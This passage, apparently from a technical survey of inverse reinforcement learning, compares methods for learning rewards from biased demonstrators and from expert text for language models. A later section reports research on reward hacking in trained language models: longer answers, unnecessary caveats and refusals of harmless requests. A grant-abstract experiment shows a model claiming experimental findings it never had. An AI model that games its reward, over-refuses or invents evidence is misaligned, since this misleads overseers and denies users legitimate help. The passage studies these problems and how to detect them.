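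This calculation assumes that a single temperature describes the person. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, let a neural network learn the planner instead. Their planner takes an environment and a reward and returns a policy. They assume that the demonstrator uses the same planner in all sufficiently similar environments, and that we know the reward in some of them. The method has two steps:

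1. Train the network to predict the demonstrator's actions on the tasks with known rewards.
2. Hold the network fixed, and adjust the rewards on the other tasks until it predicts the demonstrator's actions there too.

This works only if the network learns a fairly simple rule, because a planner could match every known task and still do anything on the others.

The assumption fails if people plan differently on the new tasks. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work, or may have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Other tasks with known goals could show that the student usually underestimates work, but this only helps if the same habit affected the paper.

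### A demonstrator who is close to rational

If we don't know the reward on any task, we can assume that the demonstrator's planner is close to optimal. Shah and colleagues first train the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and use the trained network to infer initial rewards from the real demonstrations. They then train the network and the rewards together. The network starts this joint training as a near-optimal planner, but nothing limits how far training can move it from there.

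The tests of both methods used random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal planner, five biased ones, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise. The first method used 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The second used 8,000 policies with unknown rewards and 7,000 from the simulated optimal agent.

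The table gives the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods use the same type of network. The last uses an exact planning algorithm that models an optimal demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from a near-rational start | Exact planner, assumed optimal |
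|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Naïve hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Boltzmann noise only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naïve hyperbolic with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard planner. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network is much larger than this benefit. The table supports their conclusion for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner beat both learned planners even when its assumption was wrong. The exact planner did badly on most of the noisy demonstrators, and the study has no results for an exact planner that allows for noise.

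Joint training needed the near-rational start. Without it, joint training earned 2.6% of the maximum reward, even though it predicted behaviour better than any other method. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% with the near-rational start. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, yet its inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which lowers the accuracy of all the methods. Even so, choosing a method by predictive accuracy would have meant picking the one whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

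### A known reward for one action in each state

Economists usually assume that the expert is soft-optimal and that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known in each state. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that an anchor in every state determines the whole reward, given the expert's choice probabilities, the dynamics and the discount factor.

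Kang sets out the proof in three steps. Let a₀ be the anchor action and let its reward be zero.

1. For a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s). The choice probabilities therefore give the differences in Q_soft between the actions in a state.
2. Since the anchor has no reward of its own, Q_soft(s,a₀) = γ E[V_soft(s′)]. Putting this into the first equation gives V_soft(s) = γ E[V_soft(s′) | s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s). This equation contains no unknown rewards. It has only one bounded solution, because applying its right-hand side to two candidate solutions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of γ.
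3. With V_soft known, the reward of every other action is r(s,a) = V_soft(s) + log π(a|s) − γ E[V_soft(s′) | s,a].

Suppose we know that A gives the soft-optimal traveller at the junction a reward of 1 and that one of the ten exits gives a reward of 0. The traveller takes that exit 10% of the time, so the roundabout is worth −log 0.1 = 2.30. The junction is worth 1 + 1.76 = 2.76, so the reward for B is 2.76 − 0.19 − 0.9 × 2.30 = 0.50, which is correct.

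For the Boltzmann-rational traveller, the same calculation still gives B the wrong reward of −1.57. The anchor removes the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but it doesn't correct for a wrong planner, because the first two steps of the proof require a soft-optimal expert.

A wrong anchor also causes errors elsewhere. If the exits have a reward of 1, the calculation undervalues the roundabout by 1 and offsets this by adding 0.9 to the reward for B. The result still fits the traveller's behaviour exactly and ranks policies correctly at this junction. But if the city closes the roundabout and B ends the trip at once, nothing offsets the extra 0.9, and the calculation overvalues B by that amount.

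*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy, so the anchor doesn't have to be a single action. A hospital might estimate this average from patients' outcomes under standard care, even if the records leave out which treatment each patient received. It would use a separate set of records to learn how doctors choose treatments. The temperature still has to come from another source.

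The paper's method, GenPQR, can take its choice probabilities from AIRL and ignore AIRL's own reward. A simulated test with deterministic transitions compared it with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates values from the anchor action's data alone, using the same AIRL policy for both. With 200 trajectories, in which 16% of the actions were anchors, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and 25% anchors, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. A rarely chosen anchor therefore makes the reward harder to estimate, even when the anchor's own reward is certain.

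Another test had 20 actions and a second data set that recorded outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, GenPQR's error was 0.21 with a known average reward and 0.44 with an anchor action.

Other methods make assumptions about the form of the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can change at every time step. They assume either that the reward changes rarely or that it combines a small number of unknown features. For rare changes, their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, using one reward for as long as it can explain the behaviour. They prove that this finds a reward with the fewest changes. The algorithm would misdescribe someone whose tastes drift gradually, and like the anchor method it needs a soft-optimal expert.

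### A demonstrator who is still learning

A person new to a task makes fewer mistakes with experience, so their average regret shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that shrinking average regret does not reveal how much better one action is than another, using the example of a person who always chooses A over B. This person has no regret whether A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 or both are worth the same, so an observer can't tell these cases apart.

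The sizes become recoverable if the person turns into a Boltzmann-rational chooser. The formal condition is that the errors in the person's own reward estimates, added up over T choices, grow more slowly than T. The observer takes the share p(a) of past choices that went to each action and computes

R(a) = α [log p(a) − average of log p over the actions] + σ/n

where n is the number of actions, and the temperature α and the sum of the rewards σ are known.

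Suppose a film viewer at temperature 1 picks evenly between two genres for the first 100 films, and then chooses the better one 80% of the time. The true difference in reward between the genres is 1.39. The formula gives 1.21 after 1,000 films and 1.37 after 10,000, so the early choices affect the estimate less as the record grows.

Estimating rewards accurately takes much more data when some actions are rare. The error in an estimated reward is at most 2α/κ times the largest error in the choice probabilities, where α is the temperature and κ is the smallest estimated or true probability of any action. At temperature 1, an error of 0.01 in the probabilities can shift a reward by at most 0.1 if κ is 20%, but by up to 2 if κ is 1%.

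In tasks with several states, the result covers long-run values rather than rewards, and it gives less weight to states the person rarely visits. The main risk is that the person stops improving too early, since someone who settles into a bad habit looks the same as someone who has learned what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need perfect estimates of each action's value, which people with limited time and attention don't have.

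### A demonstrator known only to be suboptimal

We may not know how a demonstrator goes wrong but still be able to limit how much their mistakes cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this information without any model of the demonstrator's noise. If ε is an upper limit on a demonstrator's loss, the feasible set for that demonstrator is

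{r : best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r ≤ ε}

With several demonstrators, the method keeps only the reward functions in every demonstrator's feasible set. The values of each reward function must be non-negative and add up to 1, because a limit on losses is meaningless without a fixed scale.

In a single choice between A and B, a person who takes A with probability p loses, on average, (1 − p) times A's advantage if A is better, and p times B's advantage if B is better. The table adds one piece of information at a time. Negative numbers mean that B is better.

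| Information added | Possible values of A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|
| Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| First person takes A 80% of the time and loses at most 0.1 | −0.125 to 0.5 |
| Second person takes A 95% of the time and loses at most 0.05 | −0.053 to 0.5 |
| Second person does better than the first by at least 0.03 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from the first person's mistakes. If A were better by more than that, taking B 20% of the time would lose more than 0.1. Upper limits on losses cannot rule out a difference of zero, because choosing between equally good options loses nothing. The last row rules it out because it compares two people's performance.

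When no such comparison is available, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy we know is worse. If that policy chooses at random, this rule gives a difference of 0.5 in the third row.

The limits don't have to describe the bias. The short-sighted expert in the X–Y–Z problem loses 1.09 per trip on average, so any limit of at least 1.09, on the scale of the original rewards, keeps the true rewards in the set. But the set also contains rewards under which X really is better.

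A limit that is too low can permanently exclude the true reward, because further demonstrators can only remove more rewards from the set. If B is really better by 0.4, the first person in the table loses 0.32, which is over the limit of 0.1, so the true reward is excluded. Kim and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't know the limits should start with loose ones and tighten them while watching validation performance, which requires some outside measure of performance.

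The paper proves two bounds that hold when the limits are true. Both cap how far the best policy under the true reward can fall short of the best possible return, as measured by any reward left in the set. The first bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has low limits. The second requires enough different demonstrators to rule out every badly wrong reward, and limits close to the demonstrators' actual losses, but no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal.

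Kim and colleagues tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They used the learned reward to measure how far the return of the truly optimal behaviour fell below the best achievable return. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043, but with a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. A constant reward would score zero, the best possible value, so the rule for choosing among the feasible rewards also matters.

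They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. Their learned reward was higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

### A policy that does well under every remaining reward

Most methods pick one reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing for the worst case instead. If L(r,x) is the loss from decision x when the true reward is r, they choose the x that minimises

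max over r in the feasible set of L(r,x)

The minimum is also a guarantee, because the loss can't be larger than this if the true reward is in the set.

Suppose the loss in the choice between A and B is regret. With the information in the first row of the table, the robust policy chooses A or B with equal probability, and its worst-case regret is 0.5. In the second row, it chooses A 80% of the time, and its worst-case regret is 0.1. This copies the first person, whose limit was also 0.1. In the third row, it chooses A 90% of the time, and its worst-case regret falls to 0.048. In the last row, it always chooses A and has no regret, although the size of A's advantage is still uncertain.

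Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation learning algorithms already make a robust choice of this kind. Their own algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that the feasible set allows and returns their midpoint, so the worst-case error is half the distance between them.

In their example, an agent called Alice drives on a three-lane road and has preferences about a ball, a square and a triangle. The program had one demonstration and five comparisons. The true difference between the two policies was 0.39, and rewards in the feasible set gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set could have doubled that error. The range includes zero, so the data did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

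Robust choice protects only against the rewards in the set, and the set depends on a model of the expert. Lazzati and Metelli list different feasible sets for optimal experts, soft-optimal experts and experts with a limited loss. If we use the soft-optimal set for a short-sighted expert, the true reward isn't in it and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Which methods work with adversarial training

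Two of these ideas already work with adversarial training. GenPQR starts from AIRL's policy. Kang shows that when transitions are deterministic, an anchor turns AIRL's log π_E into the exact reward of a soft-optimal expert.

*PAGAR* (2023) combines GAIL with a form of robust choice. It trains an antagonist policy to maximise the current reward and a protagonist policy to do well under the same reward. It trains the discriminator to find rewards that favour the antagonist but still explain the demonstrations to within a set tolerance. The protagonist therefore has to do well under many plausible rewards. A later version, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the same algorithm. Both papers call the method GAIL, but their formula for the reward is AIRL's discriminator solved for f, with the class labels swapped. The demonstrations in *PAGAR* all achieved high rewards, so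 its tests don't show what happens with a biased expert.

The other methods have no adversarial version in these studies. Shah and colleagues and Shehab and colleagues tested theirs only on grids. Rob-ReL's guarantees cover finitely many states and actions, and it was tested on a problem with 12 states. The results on demonstrators who are still learning are purely theoretical. The feasible-set method uses a linear program for the grid and a neural network for the language model, with no discriminator in either case.

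| Assumption | Data needed | What it recovers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner is the same on tasks with known rewards | Demonstrations on both kinds of task, with rewards for one kind | The planner, then the rewards that affect behaviour on the other tasks | People plan differently on the new tasks |
| The planner is close to rational | Demonstrations on many similar tasks, plus simulated optimal behaviour | Approximate rewards and biases | Training explains a large bias as a preference |
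| We know one action's reward, or an average reward, in each state | Choice probabilities, dynamics, discount and temperature | The full reward of a soft-optimal expert | The expert isn't soft-optimal, or the known reward is wrong |
| The reward changes rarely or has few features | A soft-optimal policy for each time step, and the dynamics | A simple reward that fits the behaviour | The true reward is more complicated |
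| A learner's average regret shrinks to zero | A long record of choices | The best actions, but not the sizes of the rewards | The learner settles into a bad habit |
| A learner becomes Boltzmann-rational | A long record, the temperature and the sum of the rewards | Rewards in a repeated choice, or long-run values in longer tasks | The learner stays biased, or rarely tries some actions |
| We know an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss | Demonstrations from several people, with a limit for each | A set of possible rewards | A limit that is too low excludes the true reward |
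| The true reward is in a known set | The set and the intended use of the reward | A decision with a guaranteed maximum loss | The true reward is outside the set, or the guarantee is too weak to be useful |

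## Adversarial rewards for language models from expert answers

Researchers have used adversarial training to teach language models from written demonstrations since at least 2018, and to teach large models to reason since 2025. A program can check the answer to a sum but can't judge the quality of a poem or a grant proposal, though good examples of each are easy to collect. The simplest way to use such examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the language-model version of behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's text. Adversarial methods instead learn a reward from the expert's text, then use it to train the model on its own attempts.

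### Text as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The dynamics are deterministic, because choosing a token adds it to the text. A trajectory is a complete answer. The discriminator is usually another language model, called a critic or judge.

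Some of the difficulties with AIRL don't arise in text generation. When transitions are deterministic and rewards aren't discounted, the trajectory model behind AIRL agrees with a soft-optimal expert. If we treat the whole answer as a single choice, the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models also make the same predictions.

But a wrong model of the expert becomes harder to detect, because AIRL's state-only restriction no longer helps to reveal a biased expert. The logarithm of the expert's probabilities is a reward that fits any expert, and the restriction normally excludes it. With text, the finished answer is itself a state, so a state-only reward can equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of writing that answer.

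### Reasoning AIRL

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce R-AIRL, which learns from reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer. If the critic only has to separate expert traces from the model's, it can succeed by recognising the expert's style. R-AIRL therefore labels the traces differently:

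- **Positive:** all expert traces, and the model's own traces that reach the same final answer as the expert's trace for that question.
- **Negative:** the model's traces that reach a different answer, and copies of expert traces with errors added.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the added errors include flipped signs and altered numbers. For the other two tasks, ChatGPT wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers.

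The critic estimates the probability D that a token belongs to a positive trace, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). This is AIRL's reward formula, but the critic is an ordinary classifier without the policy's action probabilities built in. Each training token has the label of its whole trace, so the best critic estimates how likely the trace is to be positive given the text so far. The reward for a reasoning step is therefore closer to a forecast of the outcome than to a judgement of that step alone.

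The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly in one attempt. The R-AIRL results use scores for the last token only. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason consists of medical exam questions. The last column gives the results of training with a program that checks the final answers.

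| Task | Model | SFT | R-AIRL | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
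| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine rows, but only the gains on GSM8K were large. The other four gains were less than two points, within the margins of error. Scoring every token was less stable. With it, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on GSM8K, far below SFT, and in some runs the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy.

The learned reward was also useful after training, when picking the attempt it scored highest out of 16 improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the Qwen model that had done very badly on GSM8K, and it still reached only 55.7%.

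In another test, Fanconi and colleagues put one error into a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. In the best case, the drop was within about seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The errors were of the same kinds as those in the critic's training data, so the test gives little evidence of how well the reward locates unfamiliar mistakes.

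### The expert as an answer key

AIRL treats an expert's answers as noisy choices. R-AIRL uses each expert answer as the key for marking the model's attempts at that question.

Suppose experts get a type of question right 90% of the time and otherwise always make the same mistake. AIRL's f would be log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 higher for the right answer than for the mistake. In R-AIRL, the model's answer agrees with the expert's 90% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is the mistake. If we count only the model's own traces, the best critic gives these answers rewards of 2.20 and −2.20, a gap of 4.39. The labels double the apparent strength of the experts' preference, but the right answer still gets the higher reward, so the model can become more accurate than the experts.

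If 90% of the experts make the mistake, the signs reverse, so R-AIRL labels the model's correct reasoning as negative most of the time and the trained model makes the mistake more consistently than the experts did. The labels work like the confidence scores used to weight demonstrations, but they come from the experts themselves, so they provide no outside check. Fanconi and colleagues did not test experts who share a wrong answer.

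They tested whether the critic relies on style, using a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K. Adding the agreement labels raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 56% and the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding all the types of corrupted trace raised the correlation with correctness to 0.54, while the correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Corrupted traces keep the expert's style, so a habit that all the experts share appears in both the expert and corrupted traces and is less useful to the critic for telling them apart.

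### A critic that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use expert answers without any reasoning traces. Their method, RARO, starts from the assumption that training maximises reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, π_ref. The best policy for question q is then

π(a|q) = π_ref(a|q) exp(r(a,q)/β) / Z(q)

where a is the whole answer and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If π_ref gave every answer the same probability, this would be the maximum-entropy model at temperature β. A program could then fit r by maximum likelihood, as guided cost learning does.

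The final version of RARO replaces this reward with a comparison. The critic writes out its reasoning about one expert answer and one model answer, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. It receives 1 for picking correctly and, on the maths tasks, 0.55 for a tie, so a tie is its best choice whenever it is less than 55% confident of picking correctly. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy. Half of the critic's training pairs contain the model's older answers, because otherwise the policy could keep returning to tricks that the critic no longer detects.

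On Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four numbers to make 24, RARO scored 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for training with an answer checker. On the DeepMath problems, its largest model scored 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a checker and 66.2% for training with one. In poetry, GPT-5 picked that model's poems over the human originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT.

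### A judge that sees one answer

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use a separate judge that is given a question and one answer but never the model's reasoning. The reward in their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), is the judge's probability that the answer is a reference answer. A separate judge can be much larger than the model it trains.

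The table gives average scores between 0 and 1 on three tasks with checkable answers. Countdown-Code is a programming version of Countdown, and the chemistry task is to work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Task | SFT | RAL, judge as large as the model | RAL, larger judge | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.005 | 0.861 | 0.949 | 0.938 |
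| Countdown-Code | 0.449 | 0.718 | 0.878 | 0.858 |
| Molecular formulas | 0.945 | 0.773 | 0.816 | 0.679 |

RAL with a larger judge did at least as well as the answer checker, but Bou and colleagues trained it for longer. SFT did best on the chemistry task, which they suggest may depend less on explicit reasoning.

### What these critics do with errors and habits

RARO and RAL, like GAIL, are designed to train the model until the critic cannot distinguish its answers from the expert's. This can hold the model back if the experts make mistakes. Suppose the experts are right 90% of the time and the model, which makes similar mistakes, is right 95% of the time. RAL's best possible judge gives a right answer a reward of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95) = 0.49 and a wrong one 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05) = 0.67, which pushes the model back towards 90%. RARO's critic is similarly rewarded for choosing the wrong answer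 when a pair contains one right and one wrong answer, because the wrong one is more likely to be the expert's. R-AIRL's agreement labels would still favour the right answer.

On maths problems, RARO's critic is asked which answer is correct but is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer. When experts share a mistake, a capable critic might therefore favour the correct answer at first, until training taught it to choose the expert's.

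Neither study tested this. Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the expert answers for Countdown and removed every puzzle it could not solve. Bou and colleagues also used only correct reference answers on their checkable tasks.

However, Bou and colleagues did show that a model trained with RAL copies a habit shared by the reference answers. They asked a model for a plausible research abstract and used only biomedical abstracts as references. Neither the prompt nor the judge's instructions mentioned biomedicine, but nearly all the model's abstracts became biomedical. The experimenters wanted this result, but the model would learn an unwanted habit in the same way.

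Their test on grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health shows how this can go wrong. The model was given only a proposal's title and had to write its abstract. Human experts mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of pairs, up from 44% before training. Bou and colleagues noticed that later abstracts supported their hypotheses with supposed preliminary findings. One describes successful experiments on mice, although the model had no experimental results. Real applicants mention findings because they have them, but the judge is given only the text, so it can reward a claimed finding that has no evidence behind it.

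### A trained model as the demonstrator

GPT-5 wrote the expert answers for Countdown, and other language models wrote the traces for MMLU-Pro and MedReason. The formula with π_ref might describe such demonstrators better than it describes people if π_ref were the model their own training started from, because developers often train language models on an objective of this kind. In RARO, π_ref is the learner's starting model, so a reward fitted with that formula to GPT-5's answers would mix what GPT-5 was trained to favor with every other difference between GPT-5 and the learner's starting model. This matters less when the goal is only a good policy, as it is in RARO.

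Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply the formula where it fits better, to models trained to maximise the score from a reward model, which predicts human ratings of answers. Such training can produce reward hacking, where a model earns high scores through flaws in the reward model, for example by writing longer answers. Their method, contrastive IRL, tries to recover the reward R from samples of the model's answers before and after training. It assumes that the trained model π_E is a Boltzmann tilt of the starting model π₀, meaning that training multiplied each answer's probability by exp(R/β) and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1.

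For each question, the method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and trains a reward network to pick out the first. The probability that answer i came from the trained model is proportional to

π_E(i)/π₀(i) = exp(R(i)/β)/Z

Z is the same for all five answers, so it cancels, and the best network learns R/β plus a constant for each question. As with AIRL, the scale of the reward depends on a temperature, but here the developer knows the temperature, β, because they chose it.

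The maximum-entropy assumption is better founded for a language model trained with a KL penalty than for people, because the exact solution to that training objective is the starting model's distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). But real training may stop before reaching that solution. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equal probability, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. A fully trained model chooses A 88% of the time. If training stops when the model chooses A 70% of the time, the method infers a reward difference of 0.42 instead of 1. If training shrank every difference by the same factor, this would only rescale the reward, but the method would also infer a low reward for a good answer that training never discovered.

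Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with five known reward models. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original models, where 50% would mean equal quality. The tilt was therefore a good approximation in these cases, but the experiments did not vary how far training fell short of the optimum.

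This method is meant to detect errors in the trained model's behaviour. If training rewarded long answers, the recovered reward should favour them too. A habit that the starting model already had cancels out of the ratio unless training strengthened or weakened it.

To find the hacking, Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into many features and flagged those that were unusually strong in known examples of hacking. For excessive length, they found 22 such features, including repetition and unnecessary caveats. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged features separated hacked answers from others with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the original reward scored at most 0.72. Penalising these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

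The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, because the recovered reward does not indicate which of its features people would reject. An unnoticed kind of hacking could therefore remain in the part of the reward that the method treats as legitimate.

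## Checking a learned reward for a wrong expert model

Beigi and colleagues knew which reward models were used to train their language models, so they could compare each recovered reward with the true one. Someone who learns a reward from people usually has no true reward to compare it with, but can still look for faults, starting with the easiest checks.

### Held-out demonstrations

The first check is to set some demonstrations aside before training and measure how well the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward predicts them. Holding out whole trips is best, because steps from the same trip resemble one another. Behavioural cloning on the same training data gives a score for comparison.

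A reward that depends on the action can pass this check whatever the expert's biases, because for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is such a reward that makes the policy soft-optimal. A state-only reward can pass too. For example, the one learned from the short-sighted expert in the X–Y–Z problem has a log loss of 0.60 per choice, the lowest possible for an expert who takes the route to Z 29% of the time.

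*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the expert doesn't decide as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, where the fitted functions can't represent the right policy or values. Held-out data can expose statistical misspecification, as well as overfitting and failed training. If an action-dependent reward predicts much worse than cloning does, the expert's biases are not the cause, because the reward log π_E would have reproduced the expert's behaviour, including those biases.

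If there are only a few actions, training can also be checked without held-out data. For the best discriminator, exp(f) summed over the actions in a state equals d_E(s)/d_π(s), the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's. Once an action-dependent AIRL has matched the expert, this sum should be 1 in every state the expert visits, however the expert behaves. Sums far from 1 mean that training has not finished.

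If a state-only reward fits badly and an action-dependent one fits well, that is more informative, but it can still have several causes. For example, AIRL's state-only version did badly on HalfCheetah, where the expert had trained on the true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) notes that the reward in this task depends on the action and the next observation, so a poor fit is unsurprising even without a biased expert.

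### Reward heatmaps

A heatmap shows the learned reward g(s) as a colour for each state. On a grid, each cell is a state. For a robot, the map can show two variables, such as horizontal position and speed, with the others fixed at typical values. The map should show g rather than f or the discriminator's output, which both include other terms. It should leave blank any state that both the expert and the learner rarely visited, because the network's values there are unreliable.

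AIRL determines a state-only reward at best up to a constant, so reward maps from different training runs need a common baseline. Fu and colleagues subtracted a constant from each reward in their 16-state problems so that all the maps had the same mean. Maps from different random seeds should also share a colour scale. The runs don't need to be rescaled individually, because fixing the temperature at 1 already sets the size of the reward.

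If the seeds disagree, the pattern of disagreement helps to explain why. On the checkerboard grid, every move changes colour, so the white cells and the black cells each have their own arbitrary constant. Maps from two seeds may look different until we subtract a separate mean from each colour. If they then agree, they differed only in these constants; otherwise, noisy training or too little data is the more likely cause.

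Agreement between seeds does not show that the map is right. In the gym example, every successful run on the naïve hyperbolic expert's choices would produce the same map, which would look like an ordinary dislike of exercise.

Subtracting the mean can hide a bias. The reward fitted to the short-sighted expert's choices in three layouts was the true reward minus 3 at X, Y and Z, so the learned and true maps are identical once the mean is subtracted from each. But the constant penalises longer trips, and a policy trained on the learned reward goes to X in the first layout when it should go to Z. If episodes can end at different times, the constant should be printed beside the map.

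### The same expert in a changed environment

A stronger check is to change the environment, use the learned reward to predict what the expert will do there, and compare that with what the expert does. In the second X–Y–Z layout, the learned reward that makes Z worthless predicts that the short-sighted expert will choose Z 29% of the time, but the expert chooses it 86% of the time.

A few observations are enough to detect a gap this large. In ten independent choices, we would expect about three for Z if the prediction were right, and between eight and nine from the short-sighted expert. Suppose we reject the prediction if at least seven of the ten choices are for Z. If the predicted 29% were correct, we would reject it less than 1% of the time. If the choices came from the short-sighted expert, we would reject it 96% of the time.

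The failed prediction shows that the learned reward is wrong, but not yet that the standard model of the expert is wrong. Even from a far-sighted, soft-optimal expert in the first layout, AIRL could have learned a reward of 2.7 for Y and 0 for Z, with X at 1. That reward also predicts that the expert will choose Z 29% of the time in the second layout, while the far-sighted expert would choose it 86% of the time.

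Villin and colleagues show that, because of this ambiguity, a reward learned in one environment can fail in others even when the expert model is perfect. Their simulated experts were exactly soft-optimal, and the learner was given the temperature. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, the worst-case loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.182. The loss was 0.029 when the 100 demonstrations came from several environments that the program had chosen as informative.

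To test the expert model itself, we need a change whose predicted effect is the same under every reward that fits the old data. Closing eight of the exits at the junction with the ten-exit roundabout would be such a change. Under the maximum-causal-entropy model, this lowers the log-odds of B by 0.9 × log 5 = 1.45, whatever shaping the learned reward contains. For the Boltzmann-rational traveller, who took B 38% of the time, the model predicts a fall to 12%. The traveller doesn't value the choice of exits, so the true share stays at 38%. About 40 choices would be enough to tell 12% from 38% reliably.

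When no such change is available, we can check whether any single reward fits the behaviour in all the environments. The short-sighted expert fails this test only once we add a new prize and offer it at two distances. If the prize is worth 5 and the other rewards are already settled, we need roughly 70 choices at each distance to expose the contradiction, compared with the ten that ruled out the first learned reward.

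These tests can't detect a wrong temperature that is the same everywhere, because it rescales the learned reward without changing the predicted behaviour.

### A new policy trained from scratch

The next check is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from a random start, and ask people whether the new policy behaves as they wanted. The policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward is a poor substitute, because it can behave well even when training from scratch on the final reward could not produce that behavior.

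McKinney and colleagues studied this problem with rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, rather than with AIRL. On HalfCheetah, they varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the original policy improved, but new policies trained on the finished reward did worse. They suggest that the longer runs produced mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward network learned little about the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with.

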